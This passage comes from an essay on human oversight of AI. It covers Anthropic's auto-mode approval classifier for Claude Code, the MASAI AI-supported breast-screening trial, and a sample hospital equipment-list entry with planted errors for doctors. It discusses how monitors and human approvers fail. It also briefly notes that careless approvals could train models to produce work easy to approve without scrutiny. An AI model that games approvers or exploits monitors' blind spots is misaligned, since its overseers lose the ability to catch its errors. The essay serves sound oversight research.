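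These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 10 sessions in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 149 harmless manual ones and 407 harmless automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for automatic mode, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out.

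Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People working on live systems may have preferred manual approval because a mistake there would do more damage, so manual sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious harm. Or people may have used auto mode for longer tasks, in which more could go wrong. Every session also came from an account that had agreed to let Anthropic use its data.

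Even in manual mode, a person did not see every command. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that let the agent run almost any code without asking. The comparison is therefore with manual approval as people actually use it. That is the right comparison for choosing a default, but it provides little evidence about what a careful reviewer could achieve.

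On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on several of those plans. The published results come from Claude Code, where a typical mistake deletes a file or exposes a password. These results are weaker evidence about an agent that sends emails, because an email to the wrong person may not break any security rule.

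Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Someone who reviews two important changes a day has a better chance of concentrating than someone who has clicked through fifty harmless prompts. Auto mode similarly returns to asking the user only after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic has not published a seeded test of people in either situation, so nobody knows how much better reviewers do.

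### A breast-screening trial in which people and AI did well

The strongest evidence that a redesigned role can work comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low- and medium-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them.

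*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while screening found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000 instead of 5.0.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January:

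| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Some reports claimed more than the data showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the results are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its target. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is better established, and false alarms did not increase.

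Several features of the trial probably helped. The radiologists could see the scan and were trained to read it without AI, so they did not have to rely on the AI's output. The AI directed the second radiologist to the scans most likely to show cancer. A suspicious scan led to more tests before any treatment, which limited the harm from a false alarm. The screening programme could also find out later which cancers it had missed.

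The hospital's doctors have few of these advantages. They usually see only the draft, they give every letter the same attention, and they may never hear about a wrong dose. But the trial did not test these advantages separately, so we can't tell which mattered most. It also did not report how often radiologists found a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk. A hospital would need that figure to rely on radiologists to make up for the AI's misses.

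MASAI's other strength was that it compared the whole new arrangement, people and software together, with the existing one, and allowed two years for errors to come to light. Few organisations that rely on a human overseer have done either.

### Automating approvals or supporting the people who give them

Anthropic and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, both observe that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic concludes that an automatic check should take over most approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that developers should redesign their systems around what overseers need, including breaks, rotation, practice without AI, and planted errors that trigger rest or retraining when an overseer misses them. They also want to separate overseers from anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

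The case for automation is strong where an action is routine and reversible. Organisations can test a classifier on thousands of cases overnight, and it performs as well on the five-hundredth command as on the first. Asking people to approve such actions uses up attention they need for more important ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample, though it does not measure this directly.

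Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the good point that oversight gets worse if nobody maintains it. People who rarely review anything lose the knowledge they need when the automatic check fails. Developers may also train future models on users' approvals, and careless approvals would then train those models to produce work that is easy to approve without scrutiny. The researchers reject the idea that better explanations or better-behaved models will solve the problem, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

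An automatic check can also have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors, especially if both come from the same company. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which people read about 50. If people had to read 5,000 flags after an incident, it would take them almost two years at that pace. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but no published test shows how well they would do.

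The two proposals overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi include automatic checks and limits on what agents may do alone among their remedies, and Anthropic leaves the highest-stakes decisions to people. But Anthropic has measured its classifier in several ways, while most of the remedies for overseers rest on research from other kinds of work, and nobody has tested them together on people who supervise AI agents. Organisations can reasonably automate routine approvals now where a test shows that the automatic check does better, but they should spend some of the time they save on testing and training the people who handle the rest.

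### An entry for the hospital's assistant

An airline would not fly with a broken item on a general promise that the crew would be careful. The hospital's entry for its letter-writing assistant, written in the style of a minimum equipment list (MEL), might look like this. The figures are invented to show the form of an entry, not to suggest safe values for a real hospital.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
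| **Defect** | A wrong drug dose in about 1 draft in 200, either ten times too high or from before the last appointment |
| **Permitted use** | Follow-up letters to adults. For insulin, blood thinners and chemotherapy, the assistant leaves the dose blank and the doctor enters it |
| **Proviso: software** | Compares every dose with the prescribing record and stops letters that differ. If it cannot reach the record, the assistant leaves all doses blank |
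| **Proviso: doctor** | Checks every dose against the record and the notes of the last appointment before signing |
| **Proviso: hospital** | Sets aside 333 hours a month for checking, plants errors continuously, and has a pharmacist re-check 1,000 signed letters a month |
| **Required catch rate** | 99% overall. The software must stop 90% of wrong doses, and the doctors 90% of those it lets through |
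| **Next critical failure** | The prescribing record is itself out of date, so the software accepts an old dose |
| **Repair date** | 31 March 2027, 90 days after approval. The medicines safety committee may extend this once, by up to 90 days |
| **Grounds for withdrawal** | A tenfold overdose reaches a patient, the doctors fail a seeded test, or the supplier changes the model before the hospital has tested it again |

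Splitting the catch rate between the software and the doctors makes the doctors' task realistic. If the software stops 90 of the 100 wrong doses a month, the doctors can miss one of the remaining ten and the hospital still meets its target. To demonstrate a 90% catch rate, they must miss no more than two of 61 planted errors. Doctors whose true catch rate is 98% would pass that test about 88% of the time, but would almost always fail the 299-error test.

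The planted errors must be ones the software lets through, such as a dose that matches an outdated record. Otherwise the test would give the doctors credit for catching errors that the software would normally block before they saw them. The doctors also have to read the appointment notes, because if they used only the prescribing record, an out-of-date entry could cause both them and the software to miss the same error.

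The hospital should run the first test during a pilot, with a pharmacist checking every letter before it goes out. It should then keep planting errors at the same rate, because doctors would otherwise have almost nothing to find, with only about ten real errors a month left among 20,000 letters.

The hospital's entry should also name one person who can suspend the assistant without asking the managers who are counting on the savings. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, which covers a system's known failures, the overseers' authority and the procedure for raising a problem. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave the job to the other.

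That person needs a fallback. The ICO suggests planning for a return to manual work if a system fails and agreeing how long that alternative can last. If the hospital has already cut the hours doctors used to spend writing letters, it may be unable to withdraw the assistant, whatever is written in the entry.

The repair date may be the most important line. Software that can compare a dose with the prescribing record could probably also insert the correct dose, which would remove most of the defect. The committee should ask why the supplier needs even 90 days, and should grant more time only for a very good reason.
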